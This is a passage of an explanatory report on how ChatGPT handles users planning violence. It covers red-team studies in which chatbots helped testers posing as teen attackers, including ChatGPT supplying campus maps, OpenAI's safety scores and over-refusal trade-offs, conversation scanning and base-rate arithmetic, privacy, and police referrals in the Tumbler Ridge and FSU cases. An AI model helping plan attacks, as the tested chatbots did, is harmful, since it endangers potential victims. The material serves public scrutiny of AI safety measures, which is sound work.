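The best-known outside test took place before the May update. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN and posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, they tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots in November and December 2025. The chatbots helped in about three-quarters of their responses and discouraged violence in 12 per cent. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* puts the total at more than 700 responses.

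ChatGPT helped in 61 per cent of cases, according to Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*. In one school scenario, ChatGPT supplied campus maps.

The test is especially relevant to the FSU case because the testers' questions came in much the same order as the accused's. The testers began with signs of distress, moved on to past attacks and then asked about targets and weapons, according to *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*, a copy of The Verge's report. They deliberately gave the chatbot these clues, so missing context does not explain the failures well. Safe completion had also been part of GPT-5 for about three months by then, which suggests that it did not solve the problem of ordinary questions that follow alarming messages.

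Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, so refusing is technically possible. Only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. But the testers posed as attackers throughout, so a chatbot that refused every question about schools or guns would have scored perfectly. Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, though still "eyebrow-raising". The danger was also more obvious in the test scenarios than in the FSU messages, and a 13-year-old asking about rifles deserves more suspicion than an adult. The 61 per cent figure is good evidence of a serious weakness in late 2025, but it does not measure how often ChatGPT would have helped a real attacker.

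OpenAI told CNN that it had introduced a new model since the tests. None of the coverage mentions anyone repeating the experiment on ChatGPT as it worked after May 2026. Repeating it would be the obvious way to check OpenAI's own figures, and CCDH already has the scripts.

A more recent Canadian study, *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, June 2026), ran 420 adversarial conversations in six categories of harm, which were broader than planning violence. ChatGPT's app produced the harmful content in 38 per cent of runs. The version for software developers did so in 62 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the equivalent version of Claude. The researchers could not tell whether the app's extra safeguards explained the gap between the two versions of ChatGPT, because the app mostly served a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini. OpenAI's 52 per cent figure is also less reliable as a guide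 to the app, because it applies to GPT-5.5 Instant and users may be talking to a different model.

### Violence scores in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI publishes a safety report, or system card, with each major model. The cards include a score for "violent illicit behavior", which is the share of difficult test cases in which the model produces nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI builds the cases from real conversations that its models had handled badly, so the scores are a poor guide to how the model performs in ordinary use.

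According to OpenAI, the everyday chat model of August 2025 scored 0.783 on an early form of this test. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.918 that autumn. At about the same time, CCDH found that ChatGPT helped in 61 per cent of its cases. The two tests count different things, which probably explains much of the contrast. For example, a campus map breaks no obvious rule about content, but CCDH could reasonably count it as help if the user had shown an interest in attacking a school.

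More recent scores are higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August 2026 update, gives GPT-5.5 Instant 0.913 originally, 0.959 after an update in May and 0.967 after another in June. Failures therefore fell from about 9 per cent of cases to about 3 per cent. The timing suggests that the new training helped, although OpenAI does not say so. Part of the difference may be noise, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave the original model 0.934. The two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August scored 0.959 and 0.957.

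Among the slower models that reason before they reply, the score fell from 0.975 for GPT-5.2 to 0.934 for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's July card. OpenAI describes the newer models as performing similarly to the older ones, and the drop is too small to support a strong conclusion.

More importantly for the FSU case, these scores don't reflect the effect of safety summaries, because OpenAI tests the model without the surrounding safeguards. The scores also count only forbidden content, so a model that explained the safety catch exactly as ChatGPT did in 2025 might pass, and one that expressed concern would not score higher for it.

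OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a more relevant test, which uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI tested the model with and without "safety context", its name for a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. It reports significant gains with the safeguard on every set of cases. Of the published tests, this one most closely resembles the accused's last morning using ChatGPT, but OpenAI wrote and graded it too.

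### The cost to harmless users

A model that is more sensitive to signs of danger will sometimes mistake harmless users for dangerous ones. Safe completion was partly an attempt to reduce over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The reviewers' preference for the new replies suggests that it had some success. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles both harmful and harmless requests better than its predecessors, with fewer needless refusals and judgmental warnings.

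Steel and colleagues argue that over-refusal needs less outside attention, because users will leave a product that refuses too much, while nothing comparable pushes a company back towards safety. This is persuasive for common requests, since OpenAI would soon hear about it if ChatGPT stopped answering questions about cooking knives. The argument is weaker for rare and embarrassing requests. A depressed man who asks about his hunting rifle and gets a crisis number may never complain, and there are too few people like him to affect sales. Lawsuits and a criminal investigation also give OpenAI a strong reason to be cautious with these users.

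OpenAI's recent computer security safeguards show what that caution can look like. Those on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI concedes that they can inconvenience harmless users, and it lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. That remedy makes little sense for a question about a gun, because the risk doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

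According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Most people avoid these extra refusals, but the mistaken ones fall mostly on users OpenAI has flagged wrongly. OpenAI does not say whether this stricter treatment applies to questions about firearms.

OpenAI reported on the May update's side effects only in everyday chats, so the evidence is weakest for harmless users whose messages resemble an attacker's, where the update matters most. A fair test would pair each simulated attacker with a harmless person who sends nearly the same messages, such as a student reporter who is writing about media coverage of shootings and shoots clay pigeons at weekends. It would then measure how often ChatGPT withholds help from each group.

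## How OpenAI scans conversations and why attackers are hard to find

A more careful answer from ChatGPT doesn't alert anyone else that a user may be planning violence. OpenAI relies on scanning conversations for that, using a process separate from the model that answers. The main difficulty is that so few users are planning an attack that even a very accurate system would mostly flag harmless people.

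### From flag to ban

OpenAI described its scanning process on 28 April 2026, a week after Florida announced its criminal investigation. The process begins with automated tools that examine what users write and how they behave. The simpler tools include blocklists, which catch forbidden items, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Both are little help in detecting a new question that someone types in their own words, but classifiers can score such a question for signs of violence. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, which could in principle read a whole conversation and judge its overall meaning.

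When one of these tools flags material, trained staff read it in context, including the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, find that the user broke the usage policies or pass the case on for closer review. If they find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. Users can appeal. When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, and OpenAI refers some of these users to the police.

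Some measures take effect without human review. According to OpenAI's help pages, when its tools detect problematic content, the company typically warns the user or blocks the model from responding, and it bans people only in "a very limited set of circumstances". OpenAI's European transparency report for 2024 describes another automated system, which tracks each account's history of violations and sends warnings. OpenAI could therefore accumulate evidence about an account before the FSU attack, at least from messages it counted as violations.

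*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced two more changes on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. It will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, a subject the accused raised repeatedly. OpenAI said it would begin introducing these changes within weeks.

### What a second look can add

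The model that answers users has only seconds to reply, but a scanning system can run after the reply is sent and compare today's messages with last month's. Its job is to judge whether a conversation looks dangerous rather than to write a useful reply. Users need not notice a review, so the system can flag a conversation for review on a suspicion too weak to justify a refusal.

Anyone who read the accused's messages from the last morning in order would have seen "3 plus at fsu" and then, within about two hours, questions about guns and the busiest time at the student union. It would make sense to spend ten minutes reading the conversation, even at the illustrative odds of 1 to 100 worked out earlier for a similar set of questions.

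But reviewers see only what the software flags. A classifier that scores each message separately will miss the same things as a model that answers each message separately, because a question about lunchtime is not suspicious on its own. Of the tools OpenAI lists, a reasoning model that reads the whole conversation would have had the best chance of flagging this one. OpenAI does not say how many conversations its reasoning models read. Reading all of them would be expensive, so the company probably uses cheaper classifiers to choose which ones they read. If so, a conversation of ordinary questions might never reach a reasoning model.

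Scanning and review also have to be fast. The accused sent the message about three victims at about 9:28, and the shooting began at 11:57. To make any difference, the software had to flag the conversation and a person had to read it and act within those two and a half hours. OpenAI (2025) wrote that October that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. It has given no figure for how soon a person reads a flagged conversation.

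### Whether OpenAI flagged the accused's account

The public record does not show whether OpenAI flagged the suspect's account before the attack. In a statement carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said it had identified the account "after learning of the incident". This wording suggests that employees searched for the account after hearing about the shooting. Before the attack, there may have been no flag at all, an automatic warning that nobody read, or a flag that a reviewer dismissed.

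Victims' families and their lawyers allege that OpenAI failed to flag or escalate the conversations, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1487*. The chat logs they quote can't prove this, because message logs wouldn't normally show an internal flag.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes an investigations team that, in 2025, was searching for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. OpenAI was also scanning for violence by June 2025, and probably already in April, when the FSU attack took place. Its automated system detected the account of the Tumbler Ridge suspect, which the company banned that June. OpenAI's letter to Canada's AI minister also refers to a "violent activities policy" and to a system for finding people who return after a ban under it. Most likely, the FSU accused's messages did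 not trigger the scan, or triggered it too weakly for anyone to act.

Other messages could have triggered a flag for a different reason. ChatGPT broke off a sexual role-play with him days before the attack, and months earlier he had asked about contact with a 15-year-old girl. A flag would therefore not prove that OpenAI suspected a shooting, or that anyone acted on the flag. Fortune (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a father whose son took his own life says Google flagged the son's account with its Gemini chatbot 38 times in five weeks without restricting it.

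The account's moderation history, which Florida's published demands did not request, should settle the question if OpenAI has kept it.

### A hundred attackers among a billion users

A hypothetical example shows why scanning is hard. Suppose ChatGPT has a billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

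Staff then read every flagged conversation. They keep 80 per cent of the true flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones, leaving 72 attackers and about 1,000 harmless people. About one in 15 of the people still flagged is an attacker, a much higher share than before the review. But 28 attackers have been missed. The classifier failed to flag ten of them, and reviewers read the messages of the other 18 and cleared them.

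The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| What changes | Attackers left after review | Harmless people left after review | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| The classifier catches 50% of attackers | 40 | 1,000 | 3.8% |
| The classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users | 72 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| The classifier wrongly flags 0.001% of harmless users | 72 | 100 | 42% |
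| Reviewers keep 50% of true flags | 45 | 1,000 | 4.3% |
| Reviewers keep 10% of false flags | 72 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Only 10 users are planning an attack | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 users are planning an attack | 720 | 1,000 | 42% |

The catch rate determines how many attackers the system misses, but it has only a modest effect on the share of suspects who are dangerous. That share depends far more on how many harmless people become suspects and how many attackers there are. OpenAI can improve its classifier and train its reviewers, but it doesn't control or know the number of attackers.

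The company can't simply make the classifier more sensitive either. To catch more attackers, it would have to flag conversations on weaker evidence, so it would also flag more harmless ones. Suppose raising the catch rate from 90 to 95 per cent also raised the rate of false flags from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. The classifier would find five more attackers, and staff would have 900,000 more conversations to read. After review, OpenAI would have four more attackers and 9,000 more harmless people on its list.

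The workload depends on how quickly the 100,000 false flags arrive, which the example doesn't specify. If they arrive over a year and each takes ten minutes to read, about ten full-time employees could handle them. If that many arrive every day, OpenAI would need about 2,100 people reading for eight hours a day. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 messages, rather than one in every 10,000 users, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily queries would produce about 250,000 false flags a day.

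The Pulitzer Center's undated article *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. A backlog is especially damaging when a shooting could happen later the same day. OpenAI could review the most alarming conversations first, but the accused's questions about guns would have looked mild beside many other people's violent fantasies.

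The calculation also divides users too neatly into attackers and harmless people. The 1,000 false positives might include a man who is threatening his wife, a student close to suicide and someone who has thought about an attack without deciding on one. Finding them could do some good, even though none is planning a mass shooting. Others would be novelists or frightened students, for whom the best outcome is that a reviewer closes the file.

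### What research on warning signs can contribute

A catch rate of 90 per cent is generous, because it assumes that nearly all attackers give themselves away. Threat assessors use the term leakage for when an attacker tells someone else what they intend to do. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Nearly half had leaked their plans. Of those, 44.3 per cent had revealed specific plans for a mass shooting, or about one in five of all the attackers.

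Leakage was more common among attackers who had received counselling or been suicidal, and Peterson and colleagues suggest that it may be best understood as a cry for help. According to *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting*, leakage is perhaps the most critical warning sign and may be quite indirect, taking the form of a joke, a hint of coming fame or preparations such as buying weapons. Other warning signs include isolation, admiration for earlier attackers, a fixation on recognition and a preoccupation with the meaninglessness of life.

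Several of these signs resemble the accused's messages. He asked whether Timothy McVeigh was right, how many victims it takes to get news coverage and what the point of life was. But many people show the same signs, and only a tiny fraction ever attack anyone.

Mother Jones describes suicidal thoughts as a core factor in many mass shootings, but they are too common to identify attackers on their own. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That was about 1.2 million people, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). A scan for attackers that relied on this sign alone would flag twelve times as many people in a week as there were false positives in the example. Nearly all of them would need support and should not be treated as suspects.

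Studies of this kind start with known attackers and look back for warning signs, so they help estimate what share of attackers a classifier would catch. They don't measure how many harmless people show the same signs, which matters more for a classifier used on a billion people.

It is also unclear whether a message to a chatbot counts as leakage, because the usual definition requires communication to a third party. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a study of the 2018 shooting at a Pittsburgh synagogue, applies the definition strictly. The gunman had been posting on the social network Gab, but the study counts only his final post as leakage. He sent it about a minute before the attack, which was too late for a review team to read it and act.

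A person who types a question into ChatGPT may assume that no one will read it, which makes the message more like a diary entry than a threat made to a friend. Some researchers use a broader term, "leaking", which fits better. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* defines it as anything that reveals violent fantasies, an interest in earlier crimes or preparations for a new one, provided that other people who might disapprove could observe it early enough to intervene. Questions about Columbine, news coverage and guns could meet the first part of this definition. Whether they meet the second depends largely on OpenAI, because outsiders can't see the messages and its staff will read them in time only if the software flags them quickly.

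Chat records might reveal more than traditional leakage. The grand jury found no threats in the accused's school and college records, while his chats contained a year of questions about violence and suicide. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) argues that methods such as social media monitoring, behavioural threat assessment and informant reports may no longer be enough when someone radicalises in conversation with an AI. These methods mostly depend on people revealing themselves to other people.

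Chat records may also reveal less than conversations with other people. If leakage is a cry for help, someone who wants to be stopped has a reason to tell another person. Someone who only wants to know how a safety catch works can ask ChatGPT without explaining why. A friend who hears an odd remark also knows whether it is out of character, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI has only the text.

OpenAI could do the most useful research itself by comparing the accounts of users later charged with attacks to those of harmless users who asked similar questions, and measuring which signs distinguish the two groups. It would have few attackers to study, but even a small comparison would show how many harmless users each sign would flag.

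### What the companies publish

OpenAI has not published the figures needed to replace the example's guesses. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, but gives no figure for violence flags or bans. The company disclosed in October that it had made more than 200 referrals to the authorities between July and September. It did not say how many flags its staff had read to find those cases.

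European law requires more detail. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that separate spreadsheets sort the company's actions by type of violation, method of detection and restriction imposed. The spreadsheets are a poor guide to bans because OpenAI records some warnings as suspensions of service and can count several actions against one piece of content. The data cover only the European Union, so they would not include an account in Florida.

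Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts worldwide in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, so mistaken bans are a problem even if they are a small share of the total. Many people banned by mistake probably never appealed. The company doesn't separate violence from its other grounds for a ban, which include using Claude from an unsupported country, so the total is little help in estimating how many dangerous people it found.

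Better figures may come in 2027, when OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Rijo notes that OpenAI has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing the number of bans or of chats that its systems end. The most useful numbers for judging the scanning would be how many conversations the software flags for violence, what share of them reviewers dismiss, and how long a flag waits before someone reads it.

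### The privacy objection

Scanning for violence means searching everyone's conversations to find the very few people who are planning attacks. In the example, more than 99.9 per cent of the people whose chats a reviewer opens have planned no attack. They may have told ChatGPT things they would not tell a doctor or a spouse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls chat logs "digital repositories of our most sensitive and revealing information". It argues that the police should need a warrant to get them and that AI companies should resist unlawful demands for bulk surveillance.

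Scanning could weaken that protection even if every police force followed the rules. A company that searches all its users' messages and hands the worst ones to the police gives them evidence they had no grounds to ask a judge for. Once the company has built the system, a government could also press it to look for other things, such as plans for a protest.

The burden would fall more heavily on people whose writing about violence gets flagged, including novelists, abuse victims, and people who are angry or suicidal. If they learn that strangers may read their messages, some will stop confiding in ChatGPT. The scan would then lose the warning signs it depends on, and a person in crisis might lose the only place they were willing to talk. If leakage is a cry for help, as Peterson and colleagues believe, discouraging these conversations is a safety problem as well as a privacy problem.

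Many users felt betrayed when they learned about the scanning in 2025. OpenAI disclosed in a long post about mental health that it sent the conversations of users who were planning to harm others to a small team for review, and that it might tell the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the angry response. Users were probably angrier because the news appeared deep in the post.

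Defenders of scanning can reply that it already happens and that ending the search for violence would not make ChatGPT private. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) describes as unremarkable OpenAI's monitoring of its service for abuse, which many companies also do. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects the legal debate to be about whether AI companies are liable for conversations and when they must share data with the police. OpenAI also scans for child sexual abuse and says experts review that material only after a classifier flags it.

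People also read ChatGPT prompts for commercial reasons. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. It would be strange to accept this but object to people reading conversations to prevent a killing.

Still, existing scans don't justify every new kind of scan. Software that detects known abuse images only checks whether a file matches one on a list. Scanning for planned violence means predicting what a person will do next, and those predictions are usually wrong. The consequences also extend beyond OpenAI. A Washington Post review, carried in the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, found a dozen court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot transcripts. Many of the transcripts came from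 people's own devices, and in a handful of instances AI companies had reported disturbing content to the police.

Governments are requesting user data from OpenAI much more often. OpenAI says it received 75 government requests for the content of users' conversations or other material in the second half of 2025, and 146 in the first half of 2026. Requests for other data, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620. If OpenAI keeps a record of users who once looked dangerous, the police will be able to request that too.

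The objection therefore applies much more strongly to keeping and sharing the results than to the scan itself. When several warning signs appear together, a short, confidential reading by a trained person is a modest intrusion, and it removes most of the false positives. OpenAI says that it limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, but users can't verify this or find out how long a dismissed flag stays on their account. EFF wants AI companies to tell users how many government requests they receive, which OpenAI already does. OpenAI could also report how many conversations its staff read for signs of violence and how many of those turned out to be harmless.

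## When OpenAI reports a user to the police

Closing an account stops someone from using ChatGPT under that account, but it doesn't stop an attack. To help prevent one, OpenAI has to tell someone who can reach the user, usually the police. In the FSU case, it contacted them after the shooting. In the Tumbler Ridge case, its employees read the killer's messages eight months before she attacked, and the company decided not to report her.

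### What "imminent and credible" excludes

In April 2026, OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It did not define these words, so readers have to rely on their ordinary meaning.

A risk is credible if there is good reason to think the person intends the harm and could carry it out. That excludes a novelist's murder scene, a joke and a threat nobody could carry out. A risk is imminent if the harm may come soon, which excludes a teenager's talk of attacking a school one day, even if he is serious. The phrase "to others" excludes suicide. AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about an arrest in Florida, explains that OpenAI does not report users who threaten only themselves.

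The wording of OpenAI's reporting rule has barely changed since 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes the earlier version, which let reviewers report anyone they judged an imminent threat to others. OpenAI has made a more important change to how much a user must reveal before it considers the test met.

### Why a referral needs more evidence than a refusal

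Wrongly reporting a user to the police can do far more harm than wrongly refusing to answer him. A gun owner has to look in the manual if ChatGPT won't explain a safety catch. If OpenAI refers him to the police, armed officers who have read what he thought was a private conversation may come to his door. He may also be in a mental health crisis, when such a visit is most dangerous.

A simple rule captures the difference. An action is worth taking if:

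odds of an attack × chance that the action stops it × harm of the attack > harm of acting wrongly

Suppose wrongly reporting a user to the police does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a request, and reporting is ten times as likely to stop an attack. The odds that the user is planning an attack must then be 100 times as high to justify reporting as to justify refusing. If refusing makes sense at odds of 1 to 1,000, reporting makes sense at 1 to 10. These figures are invented, but they show that a "credible" threat cannot sensibly mean one that is "more likely than not". A mass shooting does so much harm that OpenAI should sometimes report people who are probably harmless.

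A referral can put a person in custody before any trial, as a Brazilian case shows. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer whom police accused of discussing, over two months, plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI supplied only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal, for example if they showed that the chatbot had been playing a character in a story.

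### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and passed it to staff. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. The Next Web (2026) reports that some recommended doing so, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

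The Wall Street Journal reported these details of the internal debate, but the public doesn't know how many employees wanted to call the police or what they argued. OpenAI explained that the messages did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. The Next Web reports that 27 people were injured.

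After the police named her, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account. Its system for spotting banned users who return had missed her. The ban had therefore given less protection than it seemed to, because she was still using an account that OpenAI had not connected to her.

Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. In a letter to him on 26 February, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025, but that OpenAI would report the same account if it discovered it today (O'Leary, 2026). She promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated systems are to violence.

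David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the changes "cold comfort" (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Altman apologised for the outcome, but neither he nor O'Leary conceded that staff had misapplied the rule as it then stood.

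Outsiders may soon be able to judge that. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs in lawsuits that victims, their families and the British Columbia government have brought against OpenAI. The logs are due to be released on 8 December, but exchanges about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had fought to keep the logs secret. It is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The logs will show what the reviewers saw, but only internal documents can explain why superiors overruled some of the reviewers.

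### The revised criteria

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may be about to commit an attack without having discussed "the target, means, and timing". Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases.

This change is sensible because people who plan violence have no reason to tell a chatbot every detail, and a checklist would miss anyone who left out the date. But it makes "imminent" harder to apply. If the user gives no time, reviewers have to infer urgency from other evidence, such as a newly acquired gun or talk of having nothing left to live for. OpenAI has not published how they do this.

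O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI had probably begun loosening its criteria before the February attack. If so, it could have applied the new standard to accounts it had already banned for violence. O'Leary said Van Rootselaar's account would have met that standard. She mentions no such review in her letter, and her wording, "if it were discovered today", covers only new discoveries.

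Tumbler Ridge also exposes a problem with requiring imminence, because such a rule tends to bring in the police when they have the least time to act. OpenAI was literally right in June 2025 that no attack was imminent, since it came eight months later, but June was also when the police, a doctor or a relative would have had the most time to intervene.

OpenAI has since introduced or promised some alternatives to calling the police. According to Constantin, since July 2026 parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. In its April statement, OpenAI also promised a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. If the suspicion is wrong, a call from a worried parent does less damage than a police visit. But relatives may be in danger too, as Van Rootselaar's were, and neither feature works unless the family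 or the user has set it up beforehand.

### The FSU messages under the revised criteria

The accused in the FSU case had supplied much of what the old criteria required. He named his university and a building on its campus, asked how to work two guns, and asked when the building was busiest. In the messages published so far, he never said he meant to shoot anyone. Dropping the need for a target, means and timing therefore makes little difference in this case, because the gap was in the evidence of intent.

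At 9:28, when he sent "what about 3 plus at fsu", a referral would have been hard to justify, because a student could have sent it out of morbid curiosity. Each later question about guns made curiosity a less likely explanation. By the time he had asked about both the guns and the student union, a reviewer who also saw his despair that morning, his year of messages about suicide and his interest in earlier attackers would have had good reason to call the police. The full set of messages would probably qualify for referral under the 2026 criteria, but probably not under those of April 2025, given that OpenAI saw no credible planning in the Tumbler Ridge account two months later.

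That judgement is easier to make after the shooting than it would have been before. A referral based on the four main questions alone would fail the test above at the illustrative odds of 1 to 100, so the decision would have depended on the evidence in the rest of the account.

### Whether a warning could have come in time

Suppose software had flagged the accused's message about three victims by 9:30, and a reviewer had opened it 20 minutes later and spent ten minutes reading. If investigators had then taken half an hour to decide, and OpenAI had needed another 20 minutes to reach the right police force, the call would have come at 10:50, about ten minutes before the accused reached the campus garage.

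This timetable allows for no delays, and it starts with the message that did not yet justify a referral. If reviewers had waited for the questions about guns and the student union, they might have had less than an hour left.

Real referrals have been much slower. In the Florida case AppSo describes, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and a gun. OpenAI's system flagged the chats, staff reviewed them, and the company told the FBI, which passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on USA Today, reports that the records covered two months of messages. Detectives checked on the woman and compared the chats with texts he had sent her. The man pleaded guilty to three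 charges in August and received eight years' probation.

That referral worked well, and its slower pace gave the police time to find evidence outside the chat before they arrested anyone. This pace suited a case in which the threats had built up over time, first against the woman and later against her family too. If a user planned an attack for lunchtime the same day, OpenAI would need to phone the local police directly and perhaps tell the FBI afterwards.

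Since the messages named the student union and its busiest hours, FSU officers could have guarded the building without first finding the user. A campus officer stopped the gunman three minutes after the first shot, so even a few officers already outside might have saved lives. A referral that morning could have come in time, but it probably would not have, because OpenAI would have had to flag the messages, read them and decide whether to report them faster than anything in the public record shows it doing.

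### How often OpenAI refers users

OpenAI still refers very few users to the police, even under its more flexible criteria. It reported 200-odd referrals for July to September 2026, a little over two a day. That is about one for every four million weekly users, based on the roughly 800 million implied by its own figures in October 2025.

Rijo points out that OpenAI did not publish how many referrals led to arrests, which countries they concerned or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to news reports of two cases, the Brazilian farmer's and a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases out of 200 cannot show how often a referral is right. OpenAI would need to find out from the police what happened in the other cases to measure that, including how many of the people reported turned out to be harmless.

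Governments also ask OpenAI for user data in emergencies, and OpenAI counted 28 such requests in the first half of 2026. In those cases the authorities already had a concern, whereas a referral from OpenAI may be how they first learn of someone.

Anthropic has also referred a user to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after she told the company's chatbot, Claude, about violent ideas.

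### Should the law require it?

OpenAI currently decides for itself what to report. AppSo explains that American law on stored communications allows platforms to disclose user data in an emergency but does not require them to. In her December ruling, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that this law applies to ChatGPT.

Eby argues that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for getting it wrong. The Tumbler Ridge case supports his argument, since the people who read the messages disagreed and the company's leaders settled the matter in private. Taylor Owen, who advises the Canadian government on online safety, told Osman that using the threat of regulation to make companies regulate themselves is "the wrong approach". A common legal threshold would also prevent a dangerous user from escaping notice by moving to a company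 with laxer rules.

Supporters often compare such a duty with the one therapists have. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of a student who told his psychologist he would kill a young woman, and later did. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This duty overrides confidentiality, which matters at least as much in therapy as in a conversation with a chatbot.

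The comparison holds only in part. A therapist knows the patient, can ask questions and is trained to interpret the answers, while a reviewer at OpenAI is reading a stranger's transcript. The therapist's duty also usually concerns an identifiable victim, whereas the FSU messages pointed to a crowded building. *Tarasoff* also shows the risk of relying on the police alone. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student, found him rational and let him go, but nobody warned the woman.

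The effect of a reporting duty would depend largely on whether it covered only what a company's staff had already found or also required the company to search. American law on child sexual abuse material requires providers to report what they learn of but not to look for it. A similar rule for violence could have applied to Tumbler Ridge, where employees had read the messages, but not to FSU if, as seems likely, no employee had seen the messages in that case. It would also give companies a reason to look less, since they could not be punished for failing to report what they never read. A duty to search would remove that incentive, but it would legally require companies to inspect everyone's private conversations.

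Opponents also expect companies to report too much. If the law punishes companies for missing an attack but not for making needless referrals, a cautious company will refer every doubtful case. In the earlier example of a billion users, reviewers wrongly cleared 18 attackers. To be sure of reporting those 18, OpenAI would also have to refer the 99,000 harmless people the reviewers cleared, about 5,500 for each attacker. No police force could investigate them all properly, and the real threats would be harder to find.

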